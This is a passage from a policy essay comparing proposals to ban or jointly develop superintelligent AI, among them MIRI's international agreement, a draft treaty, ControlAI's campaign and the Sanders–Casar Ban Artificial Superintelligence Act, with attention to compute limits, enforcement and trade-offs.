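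The commenter also thought the exemption would destroy political support for the ban, because people can accept that nobody may do work that could kill everyone, even to cure cancer. They are much less likely to accept that, because the work is dangerous, a more responsible group will do it for them.

The dilemma leaves out a wide middle range of cases in which the risk depends on how the developer behaves. In those cases, a laboratory that can wait ten years for a test result should be safer than a company with a rival three months behind. Suppose racing companies have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a patient international laboratory has a 10 per cent chance. Anyone who thinks the race will otherwise continue should want the laboratory, but anyone who thinks governments could stop everybody should not, because the laboratory would add an avoidable 10 per cent risk.

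Moving slowly also helps only if researchers can learn something useful before the dangerous step. If they must build a superintelligence to discover that their safety method fails, a careful team will find out too late, just as a careless one would. This objection to a joint project is therefore much stronger if the project would build superintelligence than if it would study models slightly larger than today's.

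### MIRI's agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. The researchers cite the MAGIC paper as an example of a joint project meant to avoid racing, and reject that approach along with tighter licensing. They think the only acceptable course is to stop until the risks are under control, which could take decades.

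The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. MIRI estimates that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries halted, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The coalition would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit Hausenloy and colleagues chose, but would exempt no laboratory. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips. Owners would have to use monitored facilities to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

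At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore evade the approval rule with chips it is allowed to keep unmonitored, but would struggle to break the main prohibition. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third each year, however, then after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as a present-day 10²⁴ FLOP model in 67 days.

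MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as computing. Its researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years of normal progress in one step, and a similar advance could come with little warning. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this kind of research. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and inspectors would ensure that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

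MIRI admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It is also the most intrusive part of the plan, because finding out what scientists are working on requires much closer surveillance than counting chips. Without the research restrictions, though, the rest of the agreement would gradually stop working.

### Does MIRI leave room for a joint project?

MIRI's agreement allows for a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with due caution, but only at the end. Creating this project is one of the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, along with years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI doesn't say who would own the project or whether it would be the only one. MAGIC would start its laboratory at once to find safe methods, whereas MIRI's plan would require the methods first.

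*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allows broader exceptions. A 15-member council could grant them by a two-thirds vote for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The head of the new international agency would have to judge the work safe, and the agency would oversee it.

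Five council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, with no vetoes. Ten votes are exactly two-thirds, so the elected members could approve a training run that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all opposed. It is hard to imagine those five signing such an agreement. MIRI's November agreement would avoid this problem by letting the United States and China run the council.

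The draft prohibits superintelligence outright, but its exceptions could cover a joint laboratory doing medical research with large models, which comes fairly close to GUARD. So even people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have found it hard to draft a compute limit with no exceptions.

### Red lines and inspectors

Other critics think a "CERN for AI" distracts governments from more urgent work. They want binding "red lines", or prohibitions on what developers may build or let an AI do, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect developers. One red line would forbid letting an AI copy itself beyond human control, and another would ban superintelligence.

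Some advocates now seek a ban because they think no achievable version of a CERN for AI would do much for safety. Politicians like the idea of a new public laboratory, but one that starts now would probably stay behind the leading companies and do nothing to slow them. It would also take up money and political attention. Halting the race by merging all the companies would require rival chief executives to join one organisation, and even much smaller developers would resist. These advocates think that campaigners who want dangerous work to stop should call for that directly.

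These advocates would settle the prohibitions first and the technical details later, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Countries also agreed in 1985 to protect the ozone layer, two years before the Montreal Protocol set specific controls. Nuclear controls developed in the opposite order. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new functions. Governments that distrust one another may want to see working inspections before they accept a prohibition.

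The critics are right that another competing laboratory is a poor way to end a race. Their argument is weaker against the European and bridge-power plans, which are mainly meant to reduce dependence on American and Chinese AI. They also assume that enforcement is a bigger obstacle than science. If researchers don't know how to make advanced AI safe, red lines would give them time, but somebody would still have to pay for the research and decide where to do it.

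Red lines would require less of governments than MAGIC, because countries wouldn't have to agree on a site, divide shares or decide who holds the model weights. But red lines would still need US support, and the US president rejected international control of AI in September 2026.

### How ControlAI's demands changed

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence and, in a later phase, for GUARD. The group was still inviting criticism of the whole plan in June 2025. By November, Miotti was arguing in *TIME* for a ban. The group's public demand is now much shorter than the plan.

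ControlAI says on its campaign page that "no method exists to contain or control" superintelligence. The page describes the danger, the prohibition and the group's work with lawmakers, but does not mention a joint laboratory. ControlAI counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of the campaign. Their support is for addressing superintelligence and does not imply support for GUARD.

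Miotti proposed MAGIC in a 2023 article for *TIME*. On 23 September 2026, Miotti wrote in the same magazine that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

ControlAI no longer mentions GUARD in its campaign material, but that is not enough to show whether the group has dropped the laboratory or postponed it. *A Narrow Path* put the prohibition first, so a group that still believed in the entire plan might run the same campaign today. A ban is also easier to explain to a busy lawmaker than a laboratory that needs a treaty, a budget and a voting system.

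The change matters more for MAGIC than for GUARD, because only MAGIC would have had the option of building superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on the day Miotti's article appeared. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying either kind.

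The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MAGIC's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

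*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued three weeks before introducing the bill, compares the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would try to prevent superintelligence everywhere through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

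A less prominent part of the bill might affect companies sooner. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen notes that the bill's sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Unless regulators read the traits in the bill very narrowly, it would make today's best models illegal to own. Casar said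 the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he hoped AI would bring medical breakthroughs, but this clause goes well beyond banning a future superintelligence.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Its supporters included a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. That bill would resemble the rule in *A Narrow Path* against AIs improving other AIs.

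### Could a public laboratory build what companies can't?

Sanders and Casar propose a regulator but no laboratory. According to their summary, the ban would apply to any "person or entity" developing superintelligence, with no exception listed for public bodies. The summary leaves unclear whether a federal agency counts as an entity. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law excludes the government, so the Pentagon might argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. A clause naming government agencies would remove the doubt.

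If the prohibition covers public bodies, they could build only systems that fall short of superintelligence and have none of the six traits. That would probably rule out American participation in GUARD, whose powerful scientific AI might also be able to help design weapons. The bill is stricter on that point than ControlAI's own 2024 plan.

The ban also fits awkwardly with Sanders's earlier bill to put half of every large AI company into public ownership. Part of those companies' value comes from investors' hopes that they will build AI the ban would forbid. If both bills passed, the public would own a half share in companies together worth considerably less than the $7 trillion Sanders estimated.

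### A ban creates no monopoly, but it needs an enforcer

Sanders' support for a ban is consistent with his attacks on powerful companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". A universal ban would stop everyone from building those machines, so its supporters don't have to explain why one organisation should be allowed to, as MAGIC's advocates did.

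A ban would still concentrate power. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, two governments would initially set the rules for AI training worldwide, and inspectors would monitor chips and researchers. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse this system, but its researchers argue that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if a company managed to align it. They suggest keeping the enforcers' authority narrow, making their work transparent and sharing control among several countries.

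That comparison is reasonable, because the power to forbid a technology is smaller than the power to be the only one using it. A corrupt inspectorate could favour one country's companies or spy on innocent scientists, but it would have no superintelligence with which to replace an army or disarm its opponents.

MIRI's proposed agreement would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, but a government that broke its promise could seize them and start training. MIRI also considers a stricter plan in which countries would decommission their AI chips, so that a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. It chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI, and accepted that there would be less warning if a government broke the agreement.

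MIRI's plan would allow continued use of existing AI during a halt that could last for decades. This would also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, as MAGIC's limit might, so the plan would do little for someone whose main complaint is that there are too few AI companies. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave more room for new competitors.

Advocates of a temporary ban must also decide who may build the banned systems once it ends. If they choose a single globally monitored project, it would raise the same questions as MAGIC about who owns it and who gets a vote, although governments would have longer to answer them. MIRI suggests that leaders might require progress on the problem of concentrated power before lifting the restrictions. Sanders and Casar avoid the question by making their ban permanent, which would rule out superintelligence even if scientists someday learn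 to build it safely.

### Would a ban last without a joint project?

Supporters of a joint project can reply that a ban alone gives countries too little reason to stay in the agreement. A joint laboratory would give them discoveries to share, but the main benefit of a ban would be avoiding a catastrophe, which is hard for a government to show its voters. After ten years without one, some would wonder whether the danger had ever been real.

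MIRI's researchers concede part of this argument, saying that their proposed ban might fail because some countries don't join or because member countries hide secret projects. Leaders might then have to choose between the risk that a hidden project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. A domestic ban would be weaker still. Casar acknowledged objections to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months during such a pause.

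A joint laboratory might make the ban more durable by rewarding members and giving ambitious researchers legal work. It would also make the ban harder to police. If nobody may train above a limit, any run above it is a violation. If one laboratory is exempt, inspectors must also make sure that its chips, staff and methods aren't going to a secret project. The laboratory would also keep improving algorithms, and any improvements that leaked would reduce the number of chips a cheater had to hide. These problems could easily outweigh the gain in durability.

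The lost benefits of a halt are a better argument for a joint project. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, about a sixth of the total. A 20-year halt would then result in 200 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 10 per cent risk of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, so the halt would be worthwhile if it removed at least a quarter of that risk. If the risk were only 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 160 million lives, and the halt would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, counting only people alive today. Counting future generations would make the case for a halt much stronger.

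MIRI would preserve some of the benefits lost under a ban by allowing narrow AI, including systems for particular medical problems, and the *Tentative Draft* would let its council approve some larger runs. GUARD might save more lives than a ban, because it could work on powerful scientific systems that nobody else was allowed to build. How many more depends on whether medicine needs such general systems or specialised ones would do nearly as well.
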